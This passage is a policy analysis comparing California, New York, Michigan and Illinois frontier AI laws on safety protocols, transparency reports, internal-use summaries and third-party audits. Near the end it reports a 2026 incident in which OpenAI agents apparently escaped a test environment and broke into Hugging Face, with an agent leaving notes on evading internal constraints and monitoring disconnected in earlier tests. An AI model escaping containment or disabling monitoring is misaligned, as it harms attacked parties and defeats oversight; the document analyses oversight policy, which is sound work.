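Suppose two companies release similar tier 2 models without outside testing. The first had promised in its protocol not to release such a model until outside testers had failed to break its safeguards. The second had committed in its protocol only to "consider outside testing where appropriate". Only the first company has clearly broken the law, even though the danger to the public is the same. A developer's lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer the second company's wording.

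The early RAISE bill in the New York State Senate held developers to a standard they did not set themselves. It banned them from deploying any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and it required their safety protocols to specify "reasonable protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk. Developers would have had to defend the decision to release a model, whatever they had promised.

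Under such a ban, a court would have to decide what risk was unreasonable without any accepted way to calculate the chance of an attack, and a developer could not be sure on release day that it was complying. Gluck describes the ban as strict liability, which normally means liability without fault. The word "unreasonable" makes it look closer to negligence, which courts already apply to drugs, cars and surgeons. However, courts usually judge negligence after someone has been injured, and the ban would have applied before anything went wrong.

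The New York legislature kept the ban when it voted in June 2025, but the amendment of March 2026 appears to have removed it. According to Gluck, SB 1047 originally contained the same ban. The closest surviving provision is in Michigan's bill, which would let the Attorney General ask a court for an order if a developer's activities present an imminent critical risk. That power doesn't depend on a breach of the protocol, but it is much narrower than New York's ban because the risk must be imminent.

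Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 as "vague" on safety, partly because it has no prohibition on deployment, and describes it as providing "disclosure of intentions". That description is somewhat harsh, since a developer must also carry out the intentions it discloses, but it is fair in that the law leaves their content almost entirely to the company.

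*Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the AI developer Anthropic, proposes giving governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. That would go further than any of the three enacted laws.

### What companies have published

Anthropic was the first major company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control, and sorts model capabilities into tiers. OpenAI's 2026 framework also serves as the public summary of its safety practices under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. This is probably why it includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which California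 does not list as an incident.

OpenAI's framework has fairly concrete tiers for cyberattacks and weapons. It has none for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI considers monitoring after release more useful than testing before it. The tiers for loss of control are "exploratory" except where they concern AI that improves itself. The company notes that nobody can fully study the risk from nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

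Google DeepMind's equivalent, the Frontier Safety Framework, now also covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and internal deployment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta and xAI also published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two documents, one for legal compliance and an older one for company policy. OpenAI calls the older document, the *Preparedness Framework*, the "foundation" of its approach and says the newer one applies relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations. A promise that appears only in the older document may not bind the company under SB 53. However, the Attorney General could argue that both documents qualify as frontier AI frameworks, because the statute defines the term broadly as documented protocols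 for managing catastrophic risk.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore California law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its *Preparedness Framework*. This is an allegation, not a finding by the Attorney General. To prove it, the state would have to show which of OpenAI's commitments were legally binding and that they were worded firmly enough for the release to violate them.

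### How researchers have scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison so far. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores for each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

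Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also combined the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion, which gave a total of 54%. A company could therefore score three times the median by copying its competitors' best commitments.

The companies did worst on matters central to these laws. All twelve scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

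The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, graded nine companies in July 2026. Seven experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June, including answers to a survey, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows its grades for safety frameworks beside the SaferAI scores for the five companies in both studies.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks |
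|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two studies rank the companies in the same order, except for Meta and Google DeepMind. Because both studies use the same four headings, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods would be. The percentages look worse than the letter grades partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark from older industries.

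Neither study measures compliance with SB 53. The SaferAI researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of its newer compliance framework because they found the older document more comprehensive. They also judged only what companies had written, so a company with good safety practices but a thin document would score badly. A commitment could earn a high score even if the company had set a threshold too high to catch anything. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third with 24%.

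### Vague wording and weakened promises

The low scores support the main criticism of self-set standards, that a company can make its promises too vague to break. Stelling and colleagues found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualified significant decisions, including whether to pause development. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. Even when the wording is firm, California has no systematic way to check compliance, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out.

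Companies can also weaken a promise after making it. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August, xAI had changed this to "we may notify" and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress. The next version of its policy referred only to "historical rates", which no outsider could measure against. That version also let the company consider how much risk its model added compared with competitors' models. If several companies reason this way, each can lower its safeguards because another has already done so.

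In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, it published extensive reasons for the change. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and its reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

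SB 53 would make such changes easier to see but would not prevent them. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The law does not require the justification to be good, and the time limit could be abused. A developer could lower a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new standard on 5 March and publish the change on 31 March. A careful reader might notice the change sooner from the transparency report due at release. Michigan's bill has the same 30-day limit but requires neither a justification nor a yearly review.

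The reply to these criticisms is that developers could commit firmly to the wrong rules. They are writing rules for capabilities that do not yet exist, and a threshold that seems sensible now may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that vague and changeable wording may suit a document meant to help a company learn. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which argues that fixed thresholds could put a cautious company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, treats the level of detail in the frameworks as a choice that California still has to make as it implements the law, so officials may yet ask for more detail.

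This reply is stronger for some parts of a protocol than for others. Even the best commitments from all twelve companies combined scored only 39% on risk analysis, which suggests that good methods for measuring these risks may not exist yet. On governance they scored 75%, against a median of 20%. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and developers could appoint them without any scientific advance. Legislators could therefore leave capability thresholds to the companies for now and still require each protocol to name the person who can stop a release. New York's early bill did part of this by requiring a developer to put senior staff in charge of compliance and to write its protocol precisely enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it.

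## Transparency reports

A transparency report covers what a developer found when it applied the plans in its safety protocol to a real model. Michigan's bill would require these reports on a regular schedule, while California, New York and Illinois require them when a developer releases a model.

### Reports by the calendar and reports by release

According to the Michigan Legislature's analysis of HB 4668, each report, due at least every 90 days, covers the period from 120 days before publication to 30 days before it. The last 30 days presumably give the company time to write up its findings and remove secrets. A developer that published on 1 April 2027 and then every 90 days would have this schedule:

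| Date of publication | Period covered |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | 2 December 2026 to 2 March 2027 |
| 30 June 2027 | 2 March to 31 May 2027 |
| 28 September 2027 | 31 May to 29 August 2027 |
| 27 December 2027 | 29 August to 27 November 2027 |

Each period starts on the day the previous one ends, so the reports leave no gap. If the company published its June report ten days late, on 10 July, that report would cover 12 March to 10 June, and no report would cover the days between 2 and 12 March. If it published early, two reports would cover some of the same days.

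The disadvantage is that the public may wait months to read about a risk assessment. One finished on 1 March would appear a month later, but one finished on 3 March would not appear until 30 June, almost four months later. California is faster for a model that goes on sale, because the report is due no later than the release of the new or substantially modified model. The assessment is therefore available on the first day anyone can use the model.

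A California developer publishes a report for each model it releases, so one that releases nothing for eighteen months publishes no reports in that time. The California Legislature relies on the confidential internal-use summaries to cover the time between releases. A large frontier developer must send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies in writing. The statute gives the office no express power to reject the schedule, so a developer could propose one summary a year and argue that this was reasonable. The Illinois General Assembly added the words "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", which may give the state a veto over the schedule or may refer only to later written updates.

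### A dangerous model that nobody outside can use

The two designs differ most when a developer builds a dangerous model and doesn't release it. For each type of critical risk, Michigan's report must assess the developer's model that would be most dangerous without adequate safeguards, "whether deployed or not", if that is a different model than at the time of the last report.

| What the developer does with its most dangerous model | Michigan: public report | California: public report | California: confidential summary to the state |
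|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests it, then shelves it | Assessment of its capability | None | None expressly required |
| Lends it to outside safety testers | Assessment of its capability | None | None expressly required |
| Puts it to work inside the company | Capability, reasons for deploying it, and safeguards | None | Summary of any assessment of that use |
| Sells it to a few selected customers | Capability, reasons for deploying it, and safeguards | Full report at release | Only if the company also uses it internally |

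Michigan's reports would still leave out a lot. For each type of risk, a company with two risky models would have to assess only the riskier one, and the House analysis lists no requirement to name that model.

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic's staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release.

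If HB 4668 had been in force and Anthropic had published a report on 1 April 2026, that report would have covered the period up to 2 March. Anthropic would have had to assess the model's hacking ability in it, so the public would have learned of that ability six days before the announcement. If the reports had instead fallen on 15 March and 13 June, the model would have appeared only in the June report, more than two months after the announcement. A 90-day cycle therefore does not reliably give early warning when a model is announced six weeks after internal use begins. It works better for longer gaps, such as the roughly six months OpenAI used GPT-4 internally before launching it.

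The stronger case for Michigan's rule concerns models that developers never release. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit from them too. If that happens, a law based on releases will reveal less about the most capable models just as they become more important. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that an internal model may be able to start other AI systems, alter the code they depend on and launch new training runs, and that no check at a single moment captures the combined risk.

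*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a company publicly reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors may feel pressure to speed up their own automated research. It suggests that developers publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. Neither state's design quite does this. California keeps everything about internal use confidential, while Michigan lets developers redact their reports but has no confidential channel for them.

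### What goes into an internal-use summary

California requires "a summary of any assessment" but does not list what the summary must contain. Delaney and colleagues conclude that developers in both California and New York have significant discretion over the contents. A company could plausibly comply with two sentences saying that it had assessed its internal use and judged the risk low.

Both groups of researchers have proposed something fuller. Delaney and colleagues divide the danger into misbehaviour by the model and misuse by employees or contractors. For each, they ask about means, motive and opportunity. A developer could ask these questions, for example, when it lets a model write part of the training code for its successor.

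- For means, the developer would report how well the model performs on research and programming tests, and whether it can reason without leaving visible traces.
- For motive, it would report what the model did in "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave while it appears to be unobserved.
- For opportunity, it would report which systems the model can change, who or what monitors it, and whether testers have managed to get past the monitoring.

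A model that scores high on means might still be acceptable if it has no access to anything important. The developer would have to make that argument in writing whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The researchers propose putting the details about employees in a confidential annex, because describing the safeguards against insiders could help a malicious employee.

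Charnock and colleagues ask for more figures: how long models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and what share of the computing a company uses to run models internally goes to the models it uses for sensitive work. Officials could compare these figures from quarter to quarter, which they can't do with a statement that the risk is low.

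### The contents of a release report

In California and Illinois, every frontier developer, including a start-up, must publish seven facts with each new frontier model:

- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

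None of the seven items on the list deals with danger. A start-up could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, never test whether it helps people make weapons, and still publish a complete report. The list also leaves out how much computing was used to train the model, so readers can't tell from the report whether the law required the developer to publish one.

Large frontier developers must add summaries of four more things:

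- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their safety protocol;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps they took to follow the protocol for that model.

A company whose protocol requires few assessments will have few to summarise. Illinois also requires the assessment summaries to be machine-readable, which would let researchers collect and compare them automatically.

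Michigan's list is shorter. Besides the assessment of the most dangerous model, the report must contain the conclusions of any risk assessments made during the period and explain how and why the developer decided to deploy any model riskier than those already in use. California requires a company to summarise its test results, but not to explain why those results justified a release.

### System cards as transparency reports

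Most leading developers already published a system card or model card with each major release, describing the tests they ran on the model and the results. SB 53 lets a developer put the required information in such a card instead of writing a separate report. The Illinois text also allows this.

The shortcut saves work, and it means that in practice the law mainly affects companies that would otherwise publish late or not at all. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (Fortune, 2025). The company said it had tested the model internally but gave no details. A large frontier developer that did the same with a frontier model today would break California law.

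Two system cards from 2026, OpenAI's for GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's for Mythos Preview, show how the format fits the statutory list.

**Uses and restrictions.** OpenAI's card explains that users can choose which websites the coding agent may visit for each project. It advises them to review the output carefully and to limit the agent to trusted sites. This information is useful, but much of it is advice to users rather than a restriction that OpenAI imposes.

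**Assessments of catastrophic risk.** OpenAI assessed the model's hacking ability and its "long-range autonomy", meaning its ability to work independently over long periods. Anthropic's card describes a trial in which people worked on a virology protocol with help from a version of Mythos Preview without safety filters. The company compared them with people who used an older model and people who had no AI help. This comparison measures how much the new model adds, which is closer to the legal question of material contribution than an exam score is.

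OpenAI treated its model as "high" risk for cybersecurity and reported that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. Charnock and colleagues write that Anthropic disclosed detailed benchmark results and a significant increase in its model's hacking ability.

**Other steps under the protocol.** OpenAI's card has a section on model-specific safety training, and the company says the card also details its testing and governance process. Anthropic's card gives the date internal use began. SB 53 does not require that date, but nobody outside the company could have calculated the six-week gap without it.

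These passages show that a card can disclose considerably more than the law requires, though they don't prove that either card covers all eleven items. OpenAI's card also contained enough detail for critics to accuse the company of breaking the law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog, claims that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for when a model reaches the "high" level for cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The complaint depends on how to read this one commitment in the framework.

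OpenAI answered that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believes the model lacks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify it. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

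The Midas Project replied that OpenAI can't prove the model lacks autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said that if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

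OpenAI's position on autonomy is weaker than its position on wording. The company acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. If the safeguards depend on autonomy, a developer that can't measure it well has to decide whether to apply them when it is unsure. For weapons risk, OpenAI assumes that a model is over a threshold if it can't rule that out, which suggests that it should apply the safeguards here too.

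The outcome of a dispute over the wording may depend on which part of SB 53 the state used. The law excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, which could cover an honest reading of an ambiguous sentence. That exception applies only to statements, not to a failure to follow the protocol, so a court that preferred the Midas Project's reading could still find a violation.

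A representative of the California Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

An industry watchdog, AI Lab Watch, made a similar allegation against xAI. It said xAI had released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 in breach of a safety policy the company had just published, as Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so the alleged breach had no consequences under the law. The same breach by a large frontier developer in 2026 could lead to a civil penalty.

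### Redactions, test records and false statements

The quality of a transparency report depends on the material behind it, and the states differ on what a company may withhold and what it must keep.

| | California and Illinois | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | Trade secrets, public safety, national security, compliance with law |
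| Explanation of redactions | Yes, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit | Yes |
| Unredacted version | Developer keeps it for five years | Developer keeps it for at least five years and lets the Attorney General inspect it on request |
| Records of risk tests | No separate duty | Developer keeps tests and results for five years, in enough detail for qualified third parties to replicate them |
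| False statements | Ban on materially false or misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith | Ban on knowingly false or materially misleading statements or omissions about the required documents |

California requires only summaries, which makes redaction less important. A developer that redacts a paragraph must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but it can avoid this by writing a shorter summary that omits an unfavorable result. The main protection is then the ban on misleading statements, which the state can enforce only if it learns of the missing result.

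Michigan's duty to keep test records would make such omissions easier to find. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave novices no meaningful help with a laboratory procedure. To repeat the test, an outsider would need the questions, the instructions to the model, the number of attempts, the tools it could use and the scoring rules. If the records showed that the developer allowed one attempt per question, the outsider could allow a hundred and see whether the conclusion still held.

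An outsider who wanted to repeat a test would need the model as well as the records. The duty covers only tests and results, so if a developer withdrew and deleted a model after two years, nobody could repeat its tests, even with perfect records. The bill gives auditors a right to see the records, but not academics or the public.

California's ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk, including in interviews and blog posts, while Michigan's would cover the documents its bill requires. Michigan's expressly includes omissions but would apply only if the developer acts knowingly. A company that carelessly told the public its model had passed a test it had failed could violate California's law, which requires even honest statements to be reasonable. It would not violate Michigan's bill unless someone could show that it knew the claim was false.

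### What the Office of Emergency Services has received

California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes, now runs an online portal for critical safety incidents and internal-use summaries, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Earlier, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* told company lawyers that the office had not yet released its official system and was giving out contact details instead.

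There appears to be no public count of what the office has received. From 1 January 2027, it must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents, using anonymised and aggregated information. Johnson (2025) pointed out in the news outlet CalMatters that the public will therefore not learn which models were involved. The statute does not require any report on the internal-use summaries and exempts them from California's public records law, so even the number of companies that have filed one could stay unknown.

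SB 53 also requires little of the office once it receives the internal-use summaries. The office must review incident reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but neither provision covers the summaries. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and it does not have to reply to companies, ask them questions or compare one company with another. Illinois gives its Attorney General a role in protecting access to the summaries, which implies that the office responsible for enforcement can see them.

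The Office of Emergency Services seems to be building expertise. Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others on implementing SB 53, has since joined the office. In September 2026, Newsom ordered the office and the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety law by 16 November (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

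### Formality or useful record?

A report every 90 days could easily become routine. Michigan's assessment of the most dangerous model is required only when something has changed, so in a quiet quarter a company might publish a nearly blank document. Its lawyers would soon have a template and a reason to keep it vague, since anything specific could become evidence in a lawsuit. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a stronger form of this incentive under laws that require developers to disclose training data, where developers may rationally break the rule if the penalty is smaller than the copyright or privacy liability they would risk by complying.

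Charnock and colleagues note that some tests of a model's research ability are difficult to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. They still propose that developers report scores after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They don't expect this to be too burdensome, because companies already run the same tests for major releases.

The best argument that even a blank report is more than a formality is that it is a dated claim that nothing has changed. If a whistleblower or an accident later shows that the company had finished a much more dangerous model that quarter, investigators can compare the claim with the facts. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53's measures as "evidence-generating" for a similar reason.

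The aftermath of an attack in July 2026 suggests that regulators lack such a record. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In August, attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI about warning signs before the attack. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes what appear to be press accounts that an agent had left notes on how to escape the company's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. State officials were apparently learning about OpenAI's internal testing from journalists.

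California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, then opened an investigation and served a subpoena. On 16 November, he sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, citing CyberScoop, the complaint says that the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also blames OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" for the state not knowing the full extent of the problem. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports about the attack and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

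More frequent reports alone probably would not have helped. Michigan's reports would have shown the public how capable OpenAI's most dangerous model, released or not, was at hacking, but probably not that somebody had disconnected the monitoring in a test, because the bill requires information about safeguards only when a developer deploys or modifies a sufficiently dangerous model. California's summaries might also have missed it, since SB 53 does not specify whether testing a model counts as "internal use". OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The fuller disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose would have come closer to revealing the disconnection, because they include what monitoring a company has and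 whether the company has tried to fool it.

The reports' required contents therefore matter more than whether companies file them every 90 days or with each release. The expert recommendations that Newsom published on 18 November partly specify those contents. They include state transparency standards and a duty to disclose how much computing power a company uses to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A company can't easily replace that figure with stock wording. If the share of its computing devoted to automated research rose from 10% to 40% in two quarters, an official would see that something important had changed, even if the rest of the filing stayed the same.

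## Third-party audits

Developers write their own safety protocols and transparency reports, and outsiders see only what the companies publish. In a third-party audit, an outside firm compares a developer's promises with its internal records. Illinois will require one every year from 2028, and Michigan's bill would require one too.

### How an Illinois audit works

The engrossed text of Illinois SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party each year to audit their compliance with one section of the act. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The audited section covers the safety protocol, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and redactions. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so an auditor would check whether the company followed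 its own procedure for handling an incident, but not whether it told the state within 72 hours.

The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not specify the period it must cover. A company that hired its auditor in December 2028 could argue that it had met that year's requirement, even if the report did not appear until mid-2029.

The developer chooses the auditor without needing approval from a state body. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" to perform the audit, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This requirement concerns the auditor's past more than the team it assigns to the audit. An accounting firm that had once hired two machine-learning researchers could claim the experience and then staff the audit with accountants, although a strict reading of "competence" might rule that out.

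Two rules protect the auditor's independence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any part of the fee depend on the results. The act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would clearly count. An auditor that also earned $5 million a year from testing the developer's models would have a strong reason to keep its client happy, but a contract for services may not legally count as a financial interest.

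The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company can impose security rules to protect its secrets, its cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may make the auditor work on company premises, and it may restrict taking notes and copying or removing documents.

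Under the strictest restrictions, an auditor might have to read test logs on a company laptop in a locked room and leave without notes. The act has no procedure for resolving disputes over whether a restriction goes too far, but the auditor can make the problem public because the report must describe the nature of the information reviewed. It is also unclear whether "materials" includes a working copy of the model or interviews with staff. An auditor who can read test results but can't query the model has to trust that the company recorded the results honestly.

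The report has seven parts:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff responsibility for compliance and the power to ensure it;
- a list of the people involved in the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have;
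- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part of an audit in the early years. Audit firms already know how to check whether a compliance officer can stop a transaction, and they could use similar methods to check whether a safety officer can stop a release.

The act does not define "substantially complied". Suppose a developer promised to review every account flagged for suspicious biology questions within 24 hours, and did so for 970 of 1,000. Most auditors would probably call that substantial compliance. But if one of the 30 late reviews concerned someone planning an attack, the 97% success rate would be a poor measure of what went wrong. The report only has to describe "material" deviations, and the act leaves the meaning of that word to the auditor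 too.

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. Both offices may ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact what they see. The Attorney General, who enforces the act, could therefore know no more about the audit than the public does. However, the act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

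Nothing in the audit clause obliges a developer to follow the auditor's recommendations.

### Michigan's check for vague protocols

Under HB 4668, as summarised by the Michigan Legislature, a "reputable" auditor would report at least once a year on whether the developer had complied with its safety protocol and list any instances of non-compliance. The auditor would also report suspected violations of the bill's transparency rules. The summary's section on audits does not limit the list of non-compliance to substantial or material failures, so the report would have to include the 30 late reviews in the example above.

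The auditor would also have to identify every instance where the protocol was too unclear to determine whether the developer had complied. Illinois has no equivalent requirement. Without one, a company that sets its own rules can make an audit easier to pass by making the rules vaguer.

Michigan is more specific than Illinois about the auditor's skills. The auditor would have to employ or contract at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in foundation model safety. Michigan is weaker on independence, since the legislature's summary mentions no ban on financial interests or on fees that depend on the result. The developer would have 90 days to publish the report, three times as long as in Illinois, but the auditor could decide what to redact. The Attorney General could apparently inspect the unredacted version on request, as with the developer's other documents.

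### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two designs. A developer makes two promises in its protocol. The first is to run a named test of 200 questions about failed laboratory procedures before it releases any frontier model, and to treat a score of 60% or more as putting the model over the developer's threshold for biological weapons. The second is to apply "appropriate safeguards" to any model over that threshold.

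The developer releases four models in a year. It tests the first three before release, and they score 41%, 48% and 52%. The fourth scores 64% on 3 May. Engineers train it further on 7 May, add a filter that blocks some dangerous requests, and release it on 10 May without repeating the test.

| Question | Illinois auditor | Michigan auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Did the first three models take the test before release? | Yes | Yes |
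| Did the fourth? | An earlier version did; the auditor decides whether this is a material deviation | An earlier version did; the auditor reports non-compliance, or reports that the protocol is unclear about later changes |
| Did the developer apply safeguards to the fourth model? | Yes, a filter | Yes, a filter |
| Were the safeguards "appropriate"? | The protocol gives no standard; the auditor may simply record that safeguards existed | The auditor must report that the promise is too unclear to check |
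| Is the 60% threshold in the right place? | Outside the audit | Outside the audit |
| Is the fourth model safe to release? | Outside the audit | Outside the audit |

The auditor can check the first promise against dated records because it specifies a test and when the company will run it. A dispute still arises over how much a model may change after the test, which the protocol's drafters overlooked. The second promise gives the auditor nothing to compare the filter with. An auditor who thought the filter weak could say so in the recommendations, but would struggle to call it a breach.

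A competitor might instead promise only "appropriate testing and safeguards", run one short test on each model, and add the same filter. Its Illinois report could well list fewer violations than the first company's, because its promise is too vague to break. In Michigan, the auditor would have to list both parts of that promise as uncheckable. The competitor's protocol might also breach the bill's requirement to describe testing "in detail", which would give the Attorney General grounds to act.

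The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that this is a practical concern. It depended on wording in OpenAI's framework that the company conceded was ambiguous. An auditor with Michigan's instructions might have flagged the sentence a year earlier, when it was still easy to rewrite.

### Compliance audits and safety tests

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it said it would do. A safety test examines the model itself, for example by having biologists try to get dangerous help from it. A company that follows a weak protocol perfectly can pass an audit and still release a dangerous model, and one with a harmless model can fail because it forgot to file a document.

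Audits and model tests also require different people and different access. An auditor needs records, policies and some understanding of how a company makes decisions, while a tester needs the model, time, computing power and knowledge of the danger being tested for. The tests can also cause problems of their own, as some outside evaluators have found. California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but they don't require developers to use any.

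California's legislators blurred the distinction between testing models and auditing a company's files when they considered an audit clause for SB 53. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, supported the clause with a long passage from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The passage argues for third-party risk evaluation because thousands of people are willing to test models, and they are more diverse than a developer's own staff and have no commercial ties to the company. Those are reasons to let many outsiders test the models, but they do little to support hiring one firm to read a company's files.

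The committee also wanted auditors to evaluate whether developers were using appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk. But the clause it drafted required auditors to assess only whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check.

An early draft of New York's RAISE Act required the auditor to assess compliance with a section that banned developers from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To do that properly, an auditor would have had to judge how dangerous the model was. The scope of an audit therefore depends on the duties it checks. In Illinois, the developer's main substantive duty is to follow its own protocol, so the audit can be no more demanding than that protocol.

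### When New York dropped its audit

Successive versions of the RAISE Act show that it no longer required an audit when the New York legislature passed it, though some published accounts say otherwise.

| Date | Text or event | Audit required? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | Bill introduced | Yes, according to MultiState |
| 3 June 2025 | First amended version, S. 6953-A | Yes |
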